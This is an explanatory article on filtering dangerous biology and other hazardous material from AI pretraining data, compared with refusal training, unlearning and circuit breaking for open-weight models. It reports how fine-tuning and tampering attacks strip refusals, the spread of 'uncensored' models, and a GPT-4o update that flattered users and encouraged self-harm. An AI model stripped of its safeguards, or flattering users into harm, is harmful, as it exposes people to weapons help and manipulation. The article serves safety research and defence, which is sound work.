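# Filtering dangerous material out of AI training data, and what it means for open-weight models

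## How does filtering training data differ from teaching a model to refuse?

Data filtering means removing selected material from the text used to train an AI model, so that the model does not learn from it. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline certain requests, whatever it knows. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use both methods to keep the models from helping with serious harm, especially biological and chemical weapons. The two methods can look alike to someone using a company's website, because the model doesn't give the dangerous answer in either case. The difference becomes apparent when the company publishes the model for download, because anyone can then retrain it and the company cannot recall it.

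### From raw text to a published model

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Training adjusts these numbers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion of them, and they fit on a single high-end graphics chip.

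Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text (trillions of words and word fragments for gpt-oss), and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. Knowing some chemistry helps the model predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, so it learns chemistry even if nobody sets out to teach it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that later methods struggle to remove it.

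After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The developer then shapes its behavior in post-training, typically with example conversations and rewards for good replies. Refusal training is part of this stage, and OpenAI used it, for instance, to teach gpt-oss to turn down requests for illicit advice.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that earlier training set, so it can undo some of the effects of that training. Adversarial fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to undo those effects or to add a dangerous capability.

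An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most models labelled "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training data and the code that processed it. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the developer filtered out. Running a large model no longer requires a data centre. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop computers.

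### Three places for a restriction

Take a harmless case. A developer wants a model that is no use for chess. Chess is then the forget domain, the subject the developer wants the model not to know, and everything it should still know, from draughts to Sicilian cooking, is the retain domain. A user asks how the Sicilian Defence begins. (White moves the king's pawn forward two squares, and Black answers by moving the pawn in front of the queen's-side bishop forward two.)

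The developer can put the restriction in the training data by finding the chess texts and removing them before pretraining. The resulting model has no answer to the question. It may still respond, because a language model produces some continuation for any text, and the response may well be a confident paragraph about the defence of Sicily in the Second World War. But the moves are not in the model's weights, so clever questioning cannot draw them out. Researchers have built harmless models on this principle. *LittleLearner* (2026) restricted the training corpus to the American primary-school curriculum, up to the fifth grade, to study how a model behaves when its knowledge is controlled.

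The developer can instead leave the chess books in the training data and, during post-training, reward the model for declining questions about chess. Asked about the Sicilian Defence, this model replies that it cannot help, but the moves are still in its weights, and a user may get them by finding the right wording, known as a jailbreak. *Deep Ignorance*, an account of a filtering experiment by the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, starts from the premise that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about.

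The last possibility is software around the model. The model has the answer and writes it out, but a separate program stops it from reaching the user. An input filter checks the question before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. A user study in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used an output filter. A moderation classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, checked each reply before it appeared in the participant's browser. If the classifier flagged a reply, the system suppressed it and generated replacements until one passed.

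A company can use all three. Meta says it protects its Muse Spark model with filtered data, safety training and guardrails in the product. But a filter on the data can let through text that a filter on the replies would flag as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared how pretraining filters and guardrail models (classifiers that screen questions and replies) classify the same sentences. The pretraining filters let through a sentence advertising cannabis sweets, while two of the guardrail models labelled it unsafe and another labelled it controversial.

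The three methods also differ in how finely they can discriminate between users. Removing chess from the corpus removes it for the chess teacher and the cheat alike. A refusal can depend on the wording and context of a request, and outside software can depend on who has logged in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) concede that for dual-use information, which has both good and harmful uses, developers care about the behaviour that reaches the user, whereas filtering acts on the underlying capability. They still consider filtering the safer option for now, because robust post-training safeguards do not exist. For a model that stays on the company's servers, they suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

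Some methods fall between data filtering and refusal training. Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a model after training. Circuit breaking, another post-training method, scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen harmful content, so that it produces nonsense on the subject instead of a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry taxonomy, groups unlearning with data filtering because both aim to change what a model can do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) separates them by timing, since filtering prevents a capability from developing, while the other methods try to remove one that already exists. For open-weight models, the timing matters more than the aim. Tse and colleagues cite findings that unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, so further training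 can bring it back.

### What changes when the weights are public

Input and output filters that run on a company's servers don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on another machine. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues observe that a user who has the model can trivially disable the filter. OpenAI says that some businesses using gpt-oss will have to build extra safeguards themselves to match the protections of its hosted products.

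A company that releases a model's weights also loses its view of how people use the model. It can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

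Refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. But they can also retrain it, and a modest amount of fine-tuning is often enough to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Most users need no skill to get a model without refusals because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one competent team can remove them and publish the result for everyone else to download.

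Data filtering keeps a model from learning a capability, while refusal training teaches it not to use one. Tse and colleagues write that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user." That user may still be able to teach the model the capability from scratch. For example, someone with the weights of the chess-free model can fine-tune it on chess books. Casper and colleagues argue that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, and that the practical aim is to make this burdensome.

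Filtering and refusal training can be compared by their tamper resistance, which is how hard it is for someone who holds the weights to undo the safeguard. For filtering, this is the fine-tuning data, computation or money needed to bring the filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one on the filtered subject. If a few dollars and an afternoon are enough, filtering offers little more protection than a refusal does. If restoring the knowledge takes nearly as much as training a new model, filtering is a serious barrier to anyone but a well-funded group. Researchers can only learn which is closer to the truth by attacking filtered models and recording what it takes, not by reasoning about where the restriction sits.

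Researchers do not want to publish real weapons knowledge to test whether a model has it, so they usually test proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close to the dangerous subject. EleutherAI's experiment used a multiple-choice exam of roughly 1,200 questions on the background biology an attacker would need first. A model's failure on the proxy test is good evidence that it lacks the dangerous knowledge only to the extent that the two kinds of knowledge are correlated.

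The other complication is that some harms come from a model's propensities, such as a readiness to write insults or comply with harmful requests, rather than from its knowledge. A model has either learned a fact, such as the opening moves of the Sicilian Defence, or it hasn't, but it is much less obvious which documents a developer would have to remove to prevent a propensity.

### Two opposite kinds of removal

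The word "censorship" can cause confusion because people use it for both data filtering and refusals. Someone who objects to data filtering may say that the developer has censored the training data, meaning that the developer removed dangerous material before training the model. On sites where people share open-weight models, an "uncensored" model is one whose refusals somebody has removed after release. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so it doesn't restore what data filtering took out.

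A model can undergo both data filtering and refusal training. Suppose a model was trained on data with no chess in it and then taught to refuse chess questions. If someone removed the refusals, the model would agree to explain the Sicilian Defence but get it wrong. Politically motivated censorship, where a government or company stops a model from discussing embarrassing topics, is a separate issue.

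### What developers say they filter

Several developers of open-weight models state that they filter pretraining data for safety. OpenAI's one-sentence statement about gpt-oss is among the more specific. The company says it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The statement does not include how much text the filters removed.

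Google describes its filtering more vaguely. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the company filtered pretraining data partly to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the page that accompanies the downloadable weights, adds that the company filtered out child sexual abuse material and certain personal data, and filtered further for quality and safety in line with its policies. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, says only that the process "may also involve" filtering harmful content. None of these passages mentions knowledge about weapons.

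Meta lists data filtering among Muse Spark's protections. When it announced the open-weight version in October 2026, it cited additional safety post-training as the extra measure for open weights, but fine-tuning can weaken that kind of safeguard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the American company Reflection, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Developers who say they filter for safety can evidently mean quite different things, and only some of those filters are relevant to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

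Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, in passages ranging from about a sentence to a dedicated section, though some of these passages were about later training stages rather than pretraining. They note that developers who did not mention filtering may still have done it. EleutherAI found in 2025 that no model provider that reported safety filtering had described its method, how much data it removed, or how the filtering affected the model's capabilities.

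*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published that August, is a partial exception. It reports an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained models from scratch on filtered data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, while useful abilities held up. However, the paper reports a research result and does not describe how Anthropic prepares the data for its products.

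In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), EleutherAI director Stella Biderman gave two reasons for companies' silence. Companies guard their pretraining methods from competitors, and they worry about copyright claims over the text they used. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. So much of the detailed public evidence comes from researchers who trained their own models. EleutherAI's models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

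## Why does refusal training not survive the release of the weights?

A little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and mostly changes what the model does with it. Researchers designed unlearning and circuit breaking to change the model more deeply than refusal training does. Both look much stronger if nobody changes the weights, but a short run of fine-tuning reverses them too.

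### A wrapper around the knowledge

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. Typically it adds a small correction to their output, which the paper calls a wrapper. If the pretrained model turns an input x into f(x), the fine-tuned model turns it into g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. Someone who sees only the final output may conclude that f is gone, although the model still computes it.

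They first showed this in models small enough to examine in detail. One had learned to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly every time by counting the *a*s and adding one, which is apparently what it did. The researchers could still read the number of *a*s off its internal activity, and when they deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons, it got better at counting *a* again.

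A second experiment used small language models that write simple stories with requested features, such as a bad ending or a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned six versions not to write twists, and then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining stories had contained no twists. Two of the six versions and the control model all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training (a step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples), the two versions had reached 56% and 44%, and the control model 31%. After 300 steps, the two versions were at 69% and 81%, and the control model was at 44%. The control model took 3,000 steps to reach 81%. The percentages are noisy, and one version went from 88% down to 50% and back up to 75%. But all six versions were ahead of the control model after both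 30 and 300 steps, as one would expect if they were recovering an old skill and it was learning a new one.

Refusal training fits the same description. In a model that knows chess but declines to discuss it, f recalls the moves of the Sicilian Defence and g replaces them with an apology. Fine-tuning only has to change g to recover the moves. The amount of training this takes depends on how firmly g is established, regardless of how many chess books the model learned f from.

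### Refusals in released models

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a near-final version further to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it, and began by removing its refusals (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to near 0%, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held up. The prospect of a less capable model would therefore not deter an attacker from doing the same.

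People without OpenAI's specialists and hardware now do the same to other models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that the job no longer requires a senior data scientist. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models uploaded to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. Both figures count uploads, so they overstate the number of distinct models, but the rate of new originals clearly rose, from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. The copies are spread across many accounts, so taking down an original no longer makes the model unavailable.

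Fine-tuning can remove refusals even when nobody wants it to. A law firm that fine-tunes a general model on contracts may also make it more willing to discuss explosives. Qi and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues still list well-meant fine-tuning among the changes that bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. Jain and colleagues' explanation is that even a task that looks unrelated may draw on an ability that the wrapper covers, and that training the model to use this ability dislodges the wrapper. The firm may never notice the change, because testing how well the model drafts contracts wouldn't reveal it.

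### Scrambling the model's internal processing

Refusal training acts on the words a model outputs. Many unlearning methods act instead on its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, a widely used method of this kind. RMU trains the model so that text about the dangerous subject pushes the activations in some layers towards a fixed random direction, while the activations for harmless text stay close to what they were. In effect, the later layers receive noise whenever the dangerous subject comes up.

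Circuit breaking extends this idea from a subject to harmful answers in general. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compare the activations h that a text produces in the original model with the activations h′ in the model under training. On harmful examples, the training minimises max(0, cos(h, h′)). The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training pushes the new activations towards a right angle with the old ones. On harmless examples, it minimises the distance ‖h − h′‖, which keeps the rest of the model working. The method is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising a malicious request. A harmful answer has to pass through much the same activations however the user words the question, and the training disrupts the process at that point.

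Circuit breaking worked very well against clever prompting. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The model complied 38.1% of the time on average with refusal training alone, and 3.8% with circuit breaking added. The most effective attack against refusal training alone succeeded 91.2% of the time, but only 8.7% with circuit breaking added. Scores for general ability barely changed. However, none of these attacks involved retraining the model, which anyone who has the weights can do.

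Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They separately applied eight methods to the same Llama model to suppress its proxy knowledge of dangerous biology. The methods included RMU, circuit breaking and TAR, which was designed to withstand tampering. They then attacked each version, first through its inputs alone and then by altering its activations or weights. The table gives scores on the multiple-choice biology exam, where guessing earns 25%, and on a benchmark of conversational ability.

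| Version of the model | Biology score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The first two columns of scores show that a model treated with circuit breaking does little better than guessing and that clever inputs hardly help. Tampering brings its score back to within four points of the original model's. None of the fine-tuning in this study ran for more than 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering far better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to produce fluent text. Che and colleagues also tampered with Llama versions that other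 teams had trained to refuse harmful requests, and this overcame the refusals as well.

All the models in this comparison descend from a single model with about 8 billion parameters. The exact number of steps could well differ for other models, but the general result has held up more widely. *TamperBench* (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering and found current post-training defences largely unsuccessful. Casper and colleagues report that safety training and unlearning usually withstand dozens of steps, and that the best resistance confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps. Developers of new defences often report that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of that gap arises because one step can use many examples, but defences also tend to do worse when someone other than their developers attacks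 them.

### Hidden or removed?

One objection to these experiments is that the unlearning may have worked, and a model that improves at biology after fine-tuning on biology papers may have learned the subject again. A handful of steps isn't much time to learn biology, but the objection deserves a proper test, which Deeb and Roger (2024) devised in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

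They used facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years in which twentieth-century events took place. They made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the unlearning had erased the facts, the model could only have guessed at that last fifth. Instead, it reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This was true of all three unlearning methods they tried, and the results were similar for other kinds of facts, including biology questions. Even when the unlearning was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to retain to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

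Deeb and Roger found one exception. When they first fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods worked much better, with less than 35% of the accuracy coming back. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to remove. This doesn't help a developer whose model learned virology in pretraining, but researchers who test an unlearning method on freshly taught facts will probably think it more robust than it is.

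Training on unrelated data can also bring the knowledge back. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and another unlearning method and found that such training restored almost all of the earlier performance. When EleutherAI fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on general text unrelated to biology, the protection faded quickly, while models trained on filtered data scored no better on the biology exam than before. Unrelated text can't have taught the models the missing biology, so the circuit-broken model must have had it all along. The law firm could lose this safeguard, too, without meaning to, just by training on its contracts.

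### What refusals still prevent

Refusals are still useful in unmodified copies, which presumably make up the majority. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, which is under 2%. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss before removing its refusals, and it scored zero on one biology test because it wouldn't answer the questions. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the ordinary refusal-trained Llama model complied with only 12.4% of harmful requests when the user simply asked. Developers vary in how thoroughly they train models to refuse, however, and a refusal-trained model from the French company Mistral complied with 57.8% of the same requests.

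A refusal withholds encouragement as well as information. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told Michigan Public that he worries most about the enthusiastic replies of some uncensored models, which describe building a bomb as a great idea. He fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. A refusal at least doesn't encourage that person, or someone who comes across a dangerous subject by accident, or someone who asks on impulse and would drop the idea at the first obstacle.

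A more persistent user can get around refusals by finding a different model to download. Many people do this. The uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged about 15,500 downloads each. Many of these users may have good reasons, since security researchers and police also have uses for a model that doesn't refuse. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around uncensored models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, while the rest could be used for legitimate or malicious purposes. Michigan Public reports that a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a program that removes them.

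## How is dangerous material found and removed from a training corpus?

Post-training leaves a model's knowledge largely in place, so a developer who wants a model without dangerous knowledge has to find the relevant text before pretraining starts. The main corpus in EleutherAI's filtering experiment held about 410 million web documents, far more than people could read. Developers therefore use software to sort the documents, and it misses some dangerous ones and throws out many harmless ones.

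### EleutherAI's pipeline

EleutherAI wanted to remove biology that serves as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge. It started with 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected for the WMDP benchmark, which was also the source of the biology exam in EleutherAI's experiment. It used another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep.

The first stage of the pipeline is a blocklist. EleutherAI had a large language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers in the first collection and then check each term for relevance to biological risk. It kept only terms that had at least 40% of their uses in these papers rather than in the general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms. A program searched every document in the corpus for these terms, and the 91.58% of documents with fewer than two went straight into the training data. This kind of search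 can run on ordinary processors.

A blocklist can't distinguish a virology paper from a news story that uses two blocked terms. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a document contains the proxy knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so EleutherAI had a language model rewrite papers in these forms. EleutherAI also added roughly 75,000 web documents that a larger model had labelled. The classifier checks long documents in chunks, and one suspicious chunk is enough to remove the whole document. EleutherAI set the threshold very low, so the classifier rejects a document when the estimated probability is just over 1%.

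The models trained first on 500 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and predicts) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture with many academic papers, a stage known as annealing. The "strong" filter removes everything the blocklist flags in both stages, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter does the same in the first stage, but in the annealing text it removes only what the classifier also rejects. EleutherAI also released a model with a much more lenient filter, which uses the classifier in both stages with a threshold of 50%.

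| Filter | Documents removed from the web text | Documents removed from the annealing text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak | 0.94% | 2.02% |

Removing documents leaves less text to train on, which could make a model worse for reasons unrelated to biology. EleutherAI therefore trained each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models on a total of 550 billion tokens, which meant using some text twice for the filtered models. For the weak filter, it also replaced the documents removed from the annealing text with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same.

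Filtering added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model when the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both parts, and 0.61% with the weak filter. About half of the larger figure came from generating the rewritten examples for the classifier. These percentages count arithmetic operations, and filtering took a larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 high-end graphics chips for about a day and a half, while training a model took 128 of them about five days, so filtering used nearly a fifth as much chip time as training. Still, a developer can filter a corpus once and train many models on it. Filtering should also add a smaller percentage for larger models, because training computation grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, while filtering computation grows only with the number of tokens.

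### Precision and recall

A filter's recall is the share of dangerous documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous. In EleutherAI's tests, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the mix of test documents.

Precision can be far lower on a real corpus, because dangerous documents are much rarer there. In the test with the lower precision, they made up more than a third of the documents. Nobody has published the true figure for a real corpus, but suppose it is 0.1%. Out of 100,000 documents, 100 would be dangerous, and a filter that removes 8.42% of documents would remove 8,420. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous ones, about 99% of the documents it removed would be harmless. A filter with high recall can also leave many dangerous documents in. At the same 0.1% rate, EleutherAI's web text would contain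 about 410,000 dangerous documents, and a filter with 98% recall would miss some 8,000 of them.

EleutherAI did not measure precision or recall on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. It argues that recall must have been high enough because the filtered models did so poorly on the biology exam. To assess precision, it looked at a few randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed from the annealing text. They included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. EleutherAI concluded that false positives were probably common. Outsiders can't easily check this, because EleutherAI has withheld the removed text as a precaution.

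Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little. That makes sense if missing a dangerous document does much more harm than losing a harmless one, but some subjects lose more text than others. Most of the documents removed from the annealing text were scientific papers, many of them on medicine and public health. Another way to set the threshold is to decide in advance how much text to remove. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. Because any such cut leaves some medical text behind, *DETER* also used a training method meant to suppress what the model learns from the remaining text.

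### Why the best classifier made a poor filter

EleutherAI could start from papers that experts had already sorted, but Anthropic had no labelled documents for its experiment, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues therefore generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's models. The harmless documents were the model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. The harmful ones were answers that a version of the model without refusals gave to questions from WMDP.

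Chen and colleagues used these documents to compare several kinds of classifier. The simplest, which also needed the least computation, searched for the names of dangerous things. They left it out of the scoring because it was only meant to catch certain harms. Another classified documents by their words and pairs of words. A third used two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged a document if the specialised model was much better at predicting it. The two best were Sonnet itself, given a written description of harmful content, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94 on F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

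Sonnet was the best classifier but too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model did the scanning. In one version of the filter, Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second step. This did not help, because models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked better alone, and adding the search for names brought no consistent benefit.

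Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples capture what counts as harmful better than a written description does. The differences between the filters were small in absolute terms. The best filter's 33% relative reduction was a drop of about three percentage points on the dangerous questions, so the slight rise with Sonnet may be partly noise. But Sonnet's F1 score clearly didn't predict how useful it would be as a filter, which the researchers discovered only by pretraining models on the filtered data.

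### Filtering tokens instead of documents

EleutherAI and Anthropic both removed whole documents. When a long document contains one dangerous paragraph, this approach either discards all the harmless text with it or, if the filter keeps the document because the rest is harmless, leaves the dangerous paragraph in the corpus. For example, if one page of a novel describes the opening moves of a chess game, a developer who wants to keep chess out of the training data has to discard the whole novel or leave the moves in.

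In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. Medical text was scattered widely through their corpus of educational web pages, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents were harmless.

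A model can learn from such fragments. In 2019, Radford found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had picked up some basic French from short French quotations in a few of its English training documents.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents because no ready-made collection of labelled tokens exists. Rathi and Radford took their labels from the internal activity of an existing language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Claude models then described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified.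 In the phrase "insert the catheter", for example, this can label all three words rather than only "catheter".

This procedure took too much computation to run on an entire corpus, so Rathi and Radford ran it on a sample and used the labels to train a small classifier for the rest. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can have a medical or a computer-security meaning. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on the larger general-purpose model that EleutherAI had used.

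Once the tokens have labels, there are two ways to filter them. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the context. Removal also skips the medical tokens in training, but replaces each one with a blank placeholder so the model never reads it. This prevents the model from learning from them as context, but leaves gaps in the sentences. Both methods require a change to the training procedure, whereas a document filter changes only the data.

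Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters over a range of thresholds, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. Chess allows a more controlled comparison because a program can identify every move that responds to a check. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld these moves from models trained on game records. Removing whole games that contained a check delayed learning to respond to checks by 78–87% as much as skipping the individual moves, when both methods left the same share of those moves in the training data. Removing individual moves rather than whole games therefore made only a modest difference by itself. Most of the benefit of token filtering probably comes from catching more of the dangerous text while sparing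 the text around it.

### What label errors do

Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with the labels from the first step on 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained mistakes. To find out how much errors matter, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained new models on the resulting data. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made the filter much less effective, but further errors did less damage once the rate was high.

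In an experiment on filtering out medical text, lowering the threshold for removal partly made up for a poor classifier. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though it performs somewhat worse on everything. Real classifiers may be harder to compensate for than this experiment suggests, because their errors aren't random. A classifier that doesn't recognise one branch of a subject may let through nearly everything written about that branch.

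Good labels may also become harder to get. For labeling, Rathi and Radford used Claude models far more capable than the models they were training, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters. A company training its most capable model so far has no stronger model to label its data. But token classifiers trained on cruder labels, which covered whole sentences or documents, did only slightly worse. Token classifiers also improved on labels from a much weaker model, while document classifiers did not.

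### Other languages, images and dual-use text

EleutherAI trained its classifier on English examples, and its web text was also in English. But its annealing text included translation exercises, and the filter wrongly removed a set of French ones that mentioned drought monitoring. EleutherAI thinks the English-only training may explain such errors. A developer with a multilingual corpus would face this problem on a much larger scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English-language filter kept only 28.2% of the tokens in a raw pool of web text. Some of the rest may have been garbled English, but much of the web is in languages that an English-only safety filter wasn't built for. Each additional language needs its own blocklist terms and test documents, and people who can judge whether the labels are right.

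Casper and colleagues also list images and other media as an open problem. A keyword search can't find anything in a photographed page or diagram unless another program first converts it to text. EleutherAI's models handled only text, so its results don't show how well filtering would work for a model that also learns from images.

However accurate a classifier is, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, included virology and immunology in their definition but left out epidemiology and psychiatry. Such choices matter little for a stand-in, but with real hazards the same text often helps both attackers and defenders. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders draw on much the same knowledge. EleutherAI avoided having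 to define dangerous material itself by using the WMDP benchmark as its definition. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that classifiers look for text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove whatever text makes the model better at it, some of which may look unrelated.

### Later training stages and late discoveries

A developer can filter the pretraining text carefully and then bring dangerous material back in at a later stage. EleutherAI's annealing mixture included about 31 million academic documents, and its filters removed more material from these than from any other source in the mixture. The mixture also contained instruction-following exercises, including one that asked for a summary of an article about Ebola. When EleutherAI later trained two models further on multiple-choice questions, it first checked the questions against the blocklist. A company that fine-tunes its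 model on conversations or scientific problems would have to check those too.

Filtering only the later stages of training would take less computation, since they use far less text, but it is much less effective. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective, measured by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same level in medicine.

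Filtering mistakes are expensive because they may not show until the end of a long training run, and Casper and colleagues note that the developer may then have to start again. EleutherAI could afford to try several filters because its models were small and a $476,000 computing contract covered all its pretraining runs. A developer of a much larger model can test its filters on small models first, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also report that filtering was ineffective in tests with gpt-oss. They suspect that implementation details matter, but companies publish so little about their filters that it is hard to work out why one succeeds and another fails.

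## Does a filtered model really lack the knowledge, and what else does it lose?

The simplest way to check a filter is to train a model on the filtered text and test it on the missing subject. In most published tests, filtered models do worse than unfiltered ones, even before anyone tampers with them. But some do almost as well as unfiltered models while others show almost no knowledge of the subject, partly because the filters differ and partly because the tests do.

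### An exam that rewards guessing

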